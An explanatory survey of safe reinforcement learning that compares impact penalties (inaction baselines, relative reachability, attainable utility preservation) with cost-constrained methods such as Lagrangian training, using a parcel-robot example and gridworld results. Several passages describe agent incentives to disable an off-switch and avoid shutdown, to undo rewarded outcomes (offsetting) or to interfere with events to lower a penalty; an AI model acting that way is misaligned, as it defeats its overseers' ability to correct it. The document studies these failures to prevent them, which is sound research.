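# Impact penalties and cost constraints in safe reinforcement learning

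## What is the difference between penalising impact and limiting a cost?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that the agent receives after each action, calculated from a formula the designer wrote. Because the agent learns to pursue only what the formula counts, it can damage things the formula leaves out. Researchers have developed two broad ways to prevent this. An impact penalty is a deduction from the reward that grows with the agent's overall effect on its environment, so the designer doesn't have to list specific harms. A cost constraint requires the expected total of one particular harm, which the designer names in advance, to stay at or below a limit.

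### A robot, a parcel and some vases

For a robot that delivers parcels in an office building, the shortest route from the mailroom to the desks might run down a corridor full of fragile vases, while a longer route avoids them.

A *state* describes the whole situation at one moment, including where the robot is, what it carries and which vases are still standing. An *action* is anything the robot can do in one time step, such as moving a metre forward. Most work on impact assumes that one of the available actions is a *no-op*, which means doing nothing. A *policy* gives the probability that the robot takes each action in each state. After every action, the environment moves to a new state, sometimes with an element of chance, and the robot receives its reward. Mathematicians call this a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the chances of what happens next depend only on the present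 state and action, not on how the robot got there.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run. Designers usually shrink later rewards by multiplying them by a discount factor, a number just below 1, once for each step of delay. Chance affects the return, so training is a search for the policy with the highest *expected return*, the average over many runs.

Suppose the designer gives 10 points for a delivery and takes off 1 for each move. The corridor takes six moves and the detour eight, so without discounting the corridor earns 4 points and the detour 2. Because the reward omits the vases, a falling vase changes neither total, and the robot is indifferent to it. The robot takes the corridor, and would do so even for an advantage of a hundredth of a point. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warned that such an agent might cause major disruption for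 "even a tiny advantage for the task at hand". More training does not help, because a better-trained robot only finds the corridor more reliably.

The broken vase is a *side effect*, a change to the environment that the task did not require. It is a negative side effect because the designer would object to it. The robot's wheel marks on the carpet are also a side effect, but perhaps nobody minds them. Whether a change is a side effect depends on the task. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a vase that an agent breaks while moving between two points with eggs that it breaks to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, but breaking the eggs is not a side effect because the task requires it.

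A designer who has thought of the vases can subtract, say, 5 points for each one broken. Amodei and colleagues begin with this remedy, but point out that there can be many different kinds of "vase", such as a shorted electrical socket or a damaged wall, and it may not be feasible to list them all. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, add that the list would have to grow with the power of the system, because a more powerful system can do harm in more ways.

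### The two problems written out

With an impact penalty, the agent's problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\Big(r(s_t,a_t) - w\,D(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})\Big)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and $\max_\pi$ means that the agent looks for the policy that maximises the rest of the expression. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs that the policy produces. The sum runs over time steps $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The new part is the subtracted term, which compares $s_{t+1}$, the state that the action led to, with the *baseline* $s'_{t+1}$, often the state that would have come about if the agent had done nothing. The *deviation measure* $D$ is a formula for how far apart the two states are. The *penalty coefficient* $w \ge 0$ is a fixed weight, chosen by the designer,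 that sets how many points of reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

Krakovna and colleagues write the penalty in this form, with a baseline, a deviation measure and a weight. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) find in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that the same three parts cover most proposals in the literature, though details vary and some proposals compare actions instead of states.

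The baseline might be the state the building would be in if the robot had stayed in the mailroom. A smashed vase then adds to $D$, and so does a toppled plant that the designer never thought about, as long as $D$ measures changes of that kind. Suppose the deviations add up to 3 on the corridor route and 1 on the detour, where the robot still moves a parcel and opens some doors. At $w = 0.5$, the corridor still scores higher, with 2.5 points to the detour's 1.5. At $w = 1.5$, the corridor scores −0.5 and the detour 0.5, so the robot takes the detour. At $w = 3$, both routes score below zero, so the robot does best by staying in the mailroom.

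With a cost constraint, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d$$

Symbols that appear in both problems have the same meaning in each. The *named cost* $c(s_t,a_t)$ is a signal, separate from the reward, that records a harm the designer has specified. For the robot, it could be 1 whenever a vase breaks and 0 otherwise. The *cost limit* $d$ is the largest expected total cost the designer will accept. The inequality restricts the agent to policies that meet this limit, and the agent looks for the one with the highest return. A Markov decision process with one or more such costs, each with its own limit, is a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP.

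The limit applies to the average cost. If the robot breaks one vase on half of its trips down the corridor, always taking the corridor has an expected cost of 0.5 (again without discounting), and a limit of 0.1 rules it out. A robot that takes the corridor on one trip in five and the detour on the others has an expected cost of exactly 0.1, which the limit allows, and it earns more reward than a robot that always takes the detour. Only a limit of zero keeps the robot out of the corridor. Designers who care about single bad runs can change the condition. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention a cap on the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount, and a cap on the average cost of the worst runs.

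A penalty with a fixed weight subtracts $w$ points for each unit of harm, whether it is the first or the hundredth, and a large enough reward outweighs any amount of harm. Armstrong and Levinstein guard against that by putting an upper bound on the task reward and none on the penalty. A limit allows harm up to a set amount without penalty, and no reward can make up for exceeding it. Ray and colleagues regard this as the natural way to express a safety requirement because, in their view, there is a point beyond which lowering the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer.

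### Two choices and four combinations

The two problems differ in what they measure and in whether they penalise or limit it. These choices are independent. The designer can replace $D$ with the named cost $c$ in the first problem, or replace $c$ with an impact measure in the second, and still have a valid problem.

All four combinations occur in the literature. The best-known measures of general impact are subtracted from the reward with a fixed weight. One, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), penalises an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Another, Krakovna and colleagues' *relative reachability*, measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach other states. The ordinary deduction of 5 points per vase also uses a fixed weight, but on a named cost.

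Safety Gym, a collection of simulated robot tasks by Ray and colleagues, pairs a named cost with a limit. Its "vases" are small blocks that represent fragile objects, and the simulator reports a cost, separate from the task reward, when the robot touches or moves one. Ray and colleagues leave the limit $d$ to the human designer. The remaining combination is a limit on impact itself. Amodei and colleagues suggested in passing that a designer might give an agent a "budget" of impact rather than just a preference for small effects.

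| What is measured | Fixed weight | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| General impact | **AUP**: task reward minus $w$ times the change in the agent's ability to achieve other goals | **Impact limit**: the most task reward obtainable while total impact stays within a budget |
| A named cost | **Ordinary reward penalty**: task reward minus a set number of points for each broken vase | **Safety Gym**: the most task reward obtainable while the expected number of unsafe contacts stays at or below $d$ |

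In this table, an AUP agent and a Safety Gym agent differ both in what they measure and in whether the measure is used as a penalty or a constraint. If they behave differently on a task, either difference could be the cause, and comparing only these two agents cannot show which.

The designer decides what counts as a named cost, and the same object can be treated differently in different tasks. In the easier of Safety Gym's two constrained navigation levels, hitting a vase carries no cost, but in the harder level it does. With respect to the vase, a robot on the easier level is in the same position as the delivery robot with its original reward.

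The papers' terms and symbols can mislead. Ray and colleagues write that the agent is "penalized" for touching a vase, although the contact adds to the cost and does not reduce the reward. The fixed weight on the impact penalty is $\lambda$ in Turner and colleagues, $\beta$ in Krakovna and colleagues and $\mu$ in Armstrong and Levinstein. In work on constraints, $\lambda$ usually stands for a Lagrange multiplier, a weight on cost that the training algorithm adjusts until the policy meets the limit.

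### Harm during learning and harm afterwards

A robot that learns by trial and error will try the corridor before it has any evidence that it shouldn't. It may break a dozen vases before it finishes learning, even if the designer has set the right penalty for breaking them and the final policy never touches one. *Safe exploration* is the problem of keeping an agent from doing such damage while it learns. Poole and Mackworth's textbook discusses it in *Social Impact*, using the example of a robot that delivers coffee. The best way to deliver the coffee may be safe, but a robot that is still experimenting might hit people or throw the coffee.

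Side effects of the optimal policy come from the reward, not from learning. Lindner and colleagues isolate them by imagining an oracle that finds the best policy for the given reward without any learning. The delivery robot would still cause harm under its original reward, because the corridor is the best route by the designer's own formula. Training it in a simulator would protect the real vases during training but not afterwards.

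Amodei and colleagues had already separated the two problems. In one example, their cleaning robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way, which is a fault in the objective. In another, the robot puts a wet mop into an electrical outlet while experimenting with mopping.

Research on constraints has mostly focused on the learning phase. Ray and colleagues expect that simulators will not be good enough for some problems, so developers will have to train agents in the real world, where mistakes during training harm people. They therefore recommend measuring the average cost over all of training, as well as the return and cost of the final policy. Turner and colleagues, who study impact penalties, focus on the optimal policy. They imagine a designer who repeatedly gives the agent a reward function, watches what it does and corrects the function. The correction comes too late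 if the agent has already destroyed expensive factory equipment that the corrected goal requires.

Neither formula enforces this division of labour. The definition of a CMDP specifies which policies are acceptable, but Ray and colleagues point out that it does not by itself provide a way to stay within the limits while exploring. An agent in training can exceed $d$ for a long time before it learns to comply. Turner and colleagues expect their penalty to be compatible with methods for safe exploration.

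### Where the two ideas came from

Constraints are a considerably older idea than impact penalties. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) dealt with maximising one expected discounted reward under several inequality constraints, and the standard reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Altman wrote about engineering control, where a single controller has to balance objectives such as delay, loss and throughput, and the costs were quantities that an engineer could name. The general study of side effects in machine learning took shape in 2016 with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

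Armstrong and Levinstein's paper on an abstract penalty has 2015 on its title page but appeared online only in 2017. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, also from 2017, is a set of small test environments that includes one for irreversible side effects. Relative reachability followed in 2018 and AUP in 2019. According to Lindner and colleagues, by 2020 researchers had extended AUP to more complex environments and proposed another measure based on how well the agent could still perform future tasks. Safety Gym appeared in November 2019, while this work was under way, with a proposal that the field adopt constraints as the standard way to state safety requirements.

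Both formulations remain in use. *SGPC* (2026), a November paper on a new training method, states its problem as a CMDP with a cost function and a cost limit $d$. In the same month, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) described the side-effects literature as work that typically sets a baseline, often inaction, and penalises deviations from it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which studies agents that call software tools, also cites the penalty for making states unreachable as background.

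## How can an agent measure its impact without a list of harms?

The baseline and the deviation measure $D$ in an impact penalty are separate choices, and Krakovna and colleagues showed that each can introduce its own faults. The wrong baseline gives the agent an incentive to stop events unrelated to its task, or to undo the result of the task after it gets the reward. If the deviation measure is poorly chosen, the penalty for breaking a hundred vases can be no larger than the penalty for breaking one.

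### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, which for the delivery robot is the building as it was when the robot set off. This baseline works well where only the robot changes things. But in a real building, clock hands move and people eat their lunch. These changes count as deviation, so the robot can lower its penalty by preventing them.

Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour *interference* and illustrate it with a sushi restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent has to reach a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the sushi. Once the person has eaten, no action can restore the starting state. An agent penalised for deviating from that state can therefore reduce its penalty by taking the dish off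 the belt.

The *inaction baseline* is the state the environment would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so an empty belt doesn't count as a deviation and the agent gains nothing by interfering. Armstrong and Levinstein take "nothing" to mean that nobody ever switched the system on, while Krakovna and colleagues use a policy that takes the no-op at every step. The two can differ because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent's mere presence can influence its surroundings.

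But this baseline can lead an agent to undo what it was rewarded for doing. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for lifting it off. In the imagined run the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every later step. If the penalty is 1 point a step and 18 steps remain, an agent that leaves the vase off the belt finishes with 32 points. An agent that collects its 50 points and puts the vase back on the belt loses only a few, so it scores higher even though the vase then breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

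Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove the incentive to put the vase back on the belt. This baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, with its earlier actions unchanged. Lifting the vase counts as an impact once, at the step where the agent also receives its reward. At the next step the vase is already off the belt and would stay there if the agent did nothing, so leaving it alone incurs no penalty. The penalty also gives the agent no reason to interfere, since a no-op always has a penalty of zero.

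Turner and colleagues interpret each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit the designer's real goal. For the starting state, the assumption is that the world already suits that goal when the agent arrives. For the inaction baseline, it is that processes already under way will make the world suit the goal, and for the stepwise baseline, it is that people and processes will keep adjusting the world in response to the agent's actions. The two inaction baselines can fail where doing nothing is dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway.

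### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline misses delayed effects if it compares only one step. Suppose the robot puts a vase on a moving belt and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is intact in both the actual state and the baseline. When the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing at that step, so the baseline includes the breakage and the robot is not penalized.

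The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a simulation in which the agent does nothing from a given state onwards. The algorithm runs one rollout from the actual state and another from the baseline. The vase breaks only in the first, and this difference adds to the penalty for putting it on the belt. Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step. Krakovna and colleagues combine the comparisons at all later steps, with less weight on distant ones, so their penalty also includes effects that come after any fixed cut-off.

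The correction can be large. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps, with one auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points on that goal. Waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The one-step comparison therefore gives a penalty of only 1. If the rollouts continue past the shutdown, the comparison is between an agent that is still on and one that is off, and the penalty is 250.

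A stepwise penalty with rollouts can leave an agent with no reason to prevent a delayed harm that its own action will cause. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and the penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The inaction baseline does give it a reason, because the door never opens in the imagined run.

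Closing the door is also offsetting, but the designer wants it. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two cases by the role each change plays. The open door is only a means of reaching the shop, whereas the intact vase beside the conveyor belt is the result the task was meant to produce. The inaction baseline encourages the agent to undo both changes, while the stepwise baseline doesn't encourage it to undo either.

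Krakovna and colleagues proposed keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent would no longer benefit from undoing the result. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore side effects in those states. Many tasks have no distinct moment of completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing also has a reason to resist shutdown. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues considered offsetting unsolved and suggested using a causal model of the environment to separate the consequences of the task from everything else.

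They also criticise the rollouts. A simulation in which the agent acts once and then does nothing misjudges any action that needs a follow-up. For example, a robot that jumps in such a simulation can't prepare to land. Simulating the agent's current policy instead would avoid this.

### From unreachability to relative reachability

Once the designer has a baseline, the deviation measure has to say how far the actual state is from it. One answer is the difficulty of getting back. Krakovna and colleagues define the *reachability* of state $y$ from state $x$ as

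$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ needs to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor for reachability. If the best route takes ten steps and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, reachability is about 0.90. If no route exists, it is 0. With $\gamma_r = 1$, the number of steps no longer matters, and reachability is the highest probability of ever arriving.

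The *unreachability* measure is then

$$D_{\text{UR}}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the actual state and $s'_t$ the baseline. If the robot knocks over one vase that nobody can repair, it can never get back to the baseline, so $R = 0$ and $D_{\text{UR}} = 1$. If it knocks over a shelf holding a hundred vases, it can't get back either, and $D_{\text{UR}}$ is again 1. The measure has no higher value to assign. An agent whose task requires one irreversible action can therefore add a much worse one at the same moment without any further penalty. This is the fault that Krakovna and colleagues call insensitivity to magnitude.

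Their alternative, relative reachability, looks at all the states that the agent could have reached from the baseline:

$$D_{\text{RR}}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max\big(0,\; R(s'_t; x_j) - R(s_t; x_j)\big)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are all the states of the environment. The formula averages each state's loss of reachability compared with the baseline, counting any gain as zero. The agent therefore can't compensate for destroying one option by creating another.

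Two vases that can each be intact or broken have four possible states. Suppose the baseline is the state with both vases intact, and $\gamma_r = 1$. All four states are reachable from the baseline. After one vase breaks, only the current state and the state with both broken remain reachable. The agent has lost two of the four states, so $D_{\text{RR}} = 1/2$. After both break, it has lost three, so $D_{\text{RR}} = 3/4$. Unreachability is 1 in both cases.

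For a hundred vases, the same count gives $1 - 2^{-k}$ when $k$ of them are broken. One broken vase scores 0.5 and a hundred score almost 1, so relative reachability gives a higher penalty for more damage, but not in proportion to it. The second vase adds 0.25 and the eleventh adds less than 0.0005, because the formula gives every state equal weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, since people care much more about being able to reach some states than others.

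### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues replaced the reachability of states with the ability to achieve goals. Their example of a factory robot shows why this might work without a list of harms. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and broken equipment interferes with every product it could make. An action that does serious damage should therefore affect many goals, including some chosen without that damage in mind.

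The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. For each one, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the discounted total that it could collect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. AUP's penalty adds up the changes, compared with the no-op $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

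The units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, so AUP divides the penalty by a scale. One choice is the total value of all the auxiliary goals after a no-op, provided that the auxiliary rewards are positive:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = r(s,a) - w\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}, \qquad \text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(s,\varnothing)$$

Suppose the delivery robot has two auxiliary goals, sorting letters and arranging flowers in a vase. After a no-op, it could still earn 8 points on each. If it knocks the vase over, it could earn 8 points for the letters but only 2 for the flowers. The penalty is |8 − 8| + |2 − 8| = 6 and the scale is 8 + 8 = 16. With $w = 0.67$, the deduction is 0.67 × 6/16, or about 0.25. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, where reaching the goal earns 1 point, this deduction would be a quarter of the task reward.

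The deduction would have been the same if the action had raised the value of the flower goal from 8 to 14, because AUP penalises gains as well as losses. Relative reachability counts only losses. Turner and colleagues penalise gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that avoids shutdown can achieve more of almost every goal than one that accepts it, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from hiding in the factory when its designers came to correct it. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising all change can also discourage desirable changes.

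The two measures are closely related. If AUP has one auxiliary goal for every state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state, its values become reachabilities under certain conditions. Krakovna and colleagues treat both measures as cases of one formula, a weighted sum of differences in value. Whether a measure uses states or goals, it can count either losses or all changes.

Neither measure shows whether a change is bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. One reaction produces a small amount of toxic waste, and another produces a larger amount of harmless waste. The penalty favours the toxic reaction, and no value of $w$ corrects this. A designer could choose auxiliary goals that reflect which waste matters, but that would require specifying some of the harms, which the impact penalty was meant to avoid.

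### Preserving future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues starts from the reason why side effects matter: people may want the agent to do something else in the same environment later. Their method adds a reward for keeping such tasks achievable. In its basic form, the agent receives an extra reward in state $s$ of

$$r_{\text{future}}(s) = w\,k(s) \sum_i F(i)\,V_i(s), \qquad V_i(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

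Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state. $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the best policy would need to complete it from $s$. The factor $k(s)$ is 1 when the present task ends and $1 - \gamma$ before that. In the experiments, every state is equally likely to be the next goal. If putting flowers in the vase takes five steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, that task contributes a value of about 0.59, or 0 if the vase is broken.

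Without a baseline, this reward encourages interference. If a person is about to eat the sushi, every future task involving the sushi will become impossible, so the agent gains by taking the dish away. The paper proves this for a world with two states, where inaction leads irreversibly from the first to the second. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent has a reason to prevent that change unless the second state is at least a hundred times as likely as the first to be the next goal.

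The full method therefore adds an imaginary reference agent, which does nothing during the current task and then attempts the same future task as the real agent. The real agent receives credit for a future task only when both agents have completed it. In a deterministic environment, if the real agent needs $n$ steps and the reference agent needs $n'$, the task is worth $\gamma^{\max(n,n')}$. If the person eats the sushi when the agent does nothing, the reference agent can never complete a future task that requires the sushi, so the real agent earns nothing by saving it.

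In such an environment, the incentives match those of relative reachability with an inaction baseline, because the relative reachability penalty for each task is $\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{\max(n,n')}$ and the agent cannot affect $\gamma^{n'}$. Krakovna and colleagues also prove that, without a task reward, no policy gets more future-task reward than doing nothing. Their proof covers only deterministic environments.

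### Tests in gridworlds

Researchers tested these designs in gridworlds, simulated boards of a few dozen squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues (2018) combined each baseline with each deviation measure. Their agent kept a table of estimated values for every action in every state, trained for 10,000 episodes and stopped exploring for the last 1,000. They averaged the results over 20 runs and, for each penalty, kept the $w$ that performed best. A hidden score was 1 for the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 for the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

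The Sushi and Vase tests are the two conveyor-belt situations described above. In the Box test, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right, where it can still move it. Both routes make the exact starting state unreachable. The table lists the measures that passed each test.

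| Baseline | Sushi (interference) | Vase (offsetting) | Box (magnitude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability only | All | Relative reachability, attainable utility |
| Inaction | All | Only unreachability and loss-only relative reachability, both with $\gamma_r = 1$ | Relative reachability, attainable utility |
| Stepwise inaction | All | All | Relative reachability, attainable utility |

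Unreachability passes Sushi with the starting-state baseline because of a defect in the measure. The agent cannot return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always 1 and does not affect its choices. The two measures that are exceptions in the Vase test ignore reversible changes when $\gamma_r = 1$. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent has nothing to offset. A loss-only version of attainable utility also avoided offsetting in some runs, probably because training had not converged.

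Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner, and in Damage it can bump into a pacing person. Correction contains the off-switch, and the best outcome is for the agent to accept shutdown without reaching its goal. Offset contains the vase on the belt. In Interference, the agent can stop a pallet headed for a person. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task, and the hidden score subtracted 2 for the side effect. The main version of AUP used 30 random auxiliary goals, the stepwise baseline, and rollouts up to step 9 with a perfect model of the environment.

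| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model or rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
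| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The agent without a penalty passes the last two tests because it has no penalty to reduce. Relative reachability does worse than AUP here, but Turner and colleagues ran it with an inaction baseline and counted only losses. AUP fails Offset with that baseline, and fails Correction when it counts only losses. Turner and colleagues expect relative reachability would pass all five tests with AUP's design choices, so the results are stronger evidence for those choices than for measuring goals instead of states.

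Surprisingly, AUP avoided side effects in these environments with only five random auxiliary goals. If an agent's abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, the designer would presumably need a huge number of random goals before one happened to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues take the result as evidence that these abilities are correlated.

The 2020 paper tested the future-task method on Sushi, Box, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can trap boxes against the walls. A reward for being able to return to the starting state protected the vase. It failed on Box and the coin puzzles, where the task itself makes a return impossible, and the agent trapped every box in the two-box and three-box puzzles. When the future-task reward was calculated exactly, the agent avoided the side effects on every board where the calculation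 could run, but without the reference agent it also interfered with the sushi every time. Adding the reference agent prevented this interference, and the agent still avoided the side effects.

The exact calculation ran out of memory on the three-box puzzle. A small neural network that estimated the same reward could run on that puzzle, but it left an average of 1.04 side effects per episode there and 0.22 on Box. In the sushi restaurant, using the reference agent reduced the network's interference from 0.64 to 0.05 per episode.

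These experiments are small proofs of concept. The researchers built several of the boards to expose one fault at a time, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that they might have overlooked other bad incentives. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, so an environment with a thousand states requires a million comparisons. AUP is easier to scale because it needs only one value function for each auxiliary goal.

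### Later implementations

Researchers developed AUP further than any other design. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) reports that it also worked in SafeLife, a set of larger and more complex environments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combined a similar penalty with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action. This penalty used random auxiliary goals and the stepwise baseline, but applied only to losses.

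The environment is still a small grid, based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens to vats or people. In a level with an empty vat on the shortest path, the penalty raised the share of vats left intact from 3.8% to 99.5%. In another level without a trapped person, it raised the share only from 50% to 67%.

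The penalty also prevented damage that the designers wanted. When a person was trapped in the vat on the shortest path, the agent without a penalty rescued them in 98.7% of episodes because it smashed the vat to get past. With the penalty, the rate fell to 0.3%. Tong and colleagues then added a second term, which measures how an action changes the value of the same random goals from the trapped person's position. With both terms, the agent rescued the person in 99.8% of episodes and left 99.2% of vats intact in the level where nobody was trapped.

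That second term addresses a more general limitation. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, which may differ from other people's. For example, a robot that can open a heavy door loses no options by closing it, even if the person behind it can't open it.

Other recent work extends the idea to different kinds of agent. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines AUP's penalty for an agent that cannot observe the whole state. The agent cannot choose the no-op, which leaves the state unchanged and serves only as a point of comparison. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, apply an AUP-style penalty to language-model agents, with scores from separate overseers in place of the auxiliary value functions. Such uses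 are still unusual. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do*, most research on the side effects of language-model agents has tested for harmful actions during evaluation.

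## How does an agent learn to keep a cost within a limit?

The designer specifies the cost $c$ and the limit $d$, so a cost constraint needs no baseline or deviation measure. Learning to stay within the limit is difficult because the agent starts training without knowing which actions bring reward and which incur cost. Most algorithms convert the limit into a weight on cost and adjust that weight as the agent learns.

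### The Lagrangian method

The usual conversion is the *Lagrangian method*, a standard technique for optimisation under constraints. It replaces the constrained problem with

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)\Big]$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$, $J_c(\pi)$ is its expected total cost and $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The minimum over $\lambda$ enforces the limit. If a policy's cost is above $d$, a larger $\lambda$ always lowers the value in the brackets, so the minimum is minus infinity. If the cost is below $d$, the minimum is at $\lambda = 0$, and only the return remains. The policy with the highest value is therefore the best one that stays within the limit.

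No algorithm can apply an infinite weight, so training moves $\lambda$ a little at a time. Each round has three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes (an episode is one complete run of the task) and average the return and the cost.
2. Change the policy to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
3. Raise $\lambda$ if the average cost was above $d$ and lower it if the cost was below $d$, but never let it fall below zero.

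With a step size $\eta$ and a measured average cost $\hat{J}_c$, the third step is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_c - d)\big)$$

Suppose $d = 25$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $\lambda$ starts at 0. The first batch has an average cost of 45, which is 20 too high, so $\lambda$ rises by 0.05 × 20 to 1.0. The second batch averages 35, so $\lambda$ rises by another 0.5 to 1.5. The third averages 20, which is 5 below the limit, so $\lambda$ falls by 0.25 to 1.25. If the cost settled at exactly 25, $\lambda$ would stop changing and act as a fixed weight on cost that the designer did not have to choose, because training found it.

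In modern systems the policy is a neural network, and the second step uses *advantages*. The reward advantage $A_r$ of an action is how much more reward it brings than the policy's average behaviour in the same state, and the cost advantage $A_c$ makes the same comparison for cost. The algorithm makes an action more likely when $A_r - \lambda A_c$ is positive and less likely when it is negative. For example, an action that brings 2 more points of reward than average and 1.5 more units of cost scores 0.5 when $\lambda$ is 1.0, so the agent takes it more often. When $\lambda$ is 1.5, the same action scores −0.25, so the agent takes it less often.

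The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this change is easy to add to an existing learning algorithm. The two most common starting points are Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which both restrict how far the policy can move in one update. Adding a multiplier turns them into TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian.

### Why the multiplier lags

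In the worked example, $\lambda$ is 1.0 after a batch with a cost of 45 and 1.25 after a batch with a cost of 20. The weight on cost is higher once the agent is within the limit than it was when the agent did the most harm, because $\lambda$ is a running total of past excesses. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) identified this rule as *integral control*, a method from control engineering that tends to oscillate when badly tuned.

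The cost and $\lambda$ swing in a cycle, with $\lambda$ a quarter of a cycle behind. $\lambda$ rises for as long as the cost is above the limit, peaking when the cost comes back down to $d$. This high weight then pushes the cost well below the limit, and the agent gives up reward it could safely have earned. $\lambda$ shrinks until the pursuit of reward drives the cost up again, and the cost passes the limit when $\lambda$ is near its lowest. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or a large overshoot that was slow to settle, in most Safety Gym environments.

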